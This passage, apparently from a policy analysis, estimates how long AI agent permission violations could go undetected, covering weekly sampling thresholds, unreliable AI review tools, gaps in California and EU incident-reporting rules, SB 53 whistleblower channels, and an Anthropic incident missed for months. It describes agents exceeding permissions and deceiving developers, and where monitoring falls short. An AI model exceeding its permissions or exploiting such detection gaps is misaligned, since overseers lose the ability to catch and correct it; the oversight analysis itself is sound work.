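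The evaluators' dates are based on a weekly check of 2,000 randomly chosen tasks. They would normally expect four violations a week and might investigate at 11, which would cause a false alarm about once in seven years. They would have roughly a two in three chance of raising the alarm by day 21 and better than nine in ten by day 28. If they recognised only half the violations and still waited for 11, the chance of an alarm wouldn't pass 50% until about day 42. Missed violations are a realistic worry, since Chan told Gioino that the AI tools investigators used to review agents' records were "super, super unreliable".

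Incident reporting rules don't provide a dependable date. California's 15-day deadline applies only to critical safety incidents, and an agent exceeding its permissions may not count as one unless it causes physical harm or deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI didn't report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, perhaps partly because the scope of the EU's reporting duty is uncertain.

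An employee might speak up sooner. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with their directors every quarter. The whistleblower protection applies on any day, but the first person to notice the drift in the example may not see it as catastrophic.

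An incident can go undetected for longer than the reporting interval. One of Anthropic's four incidents involved an early version of Opus 4.6 in January 2026. Anthropic missed it in a search of about 141,000 transcripts and found it only in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.
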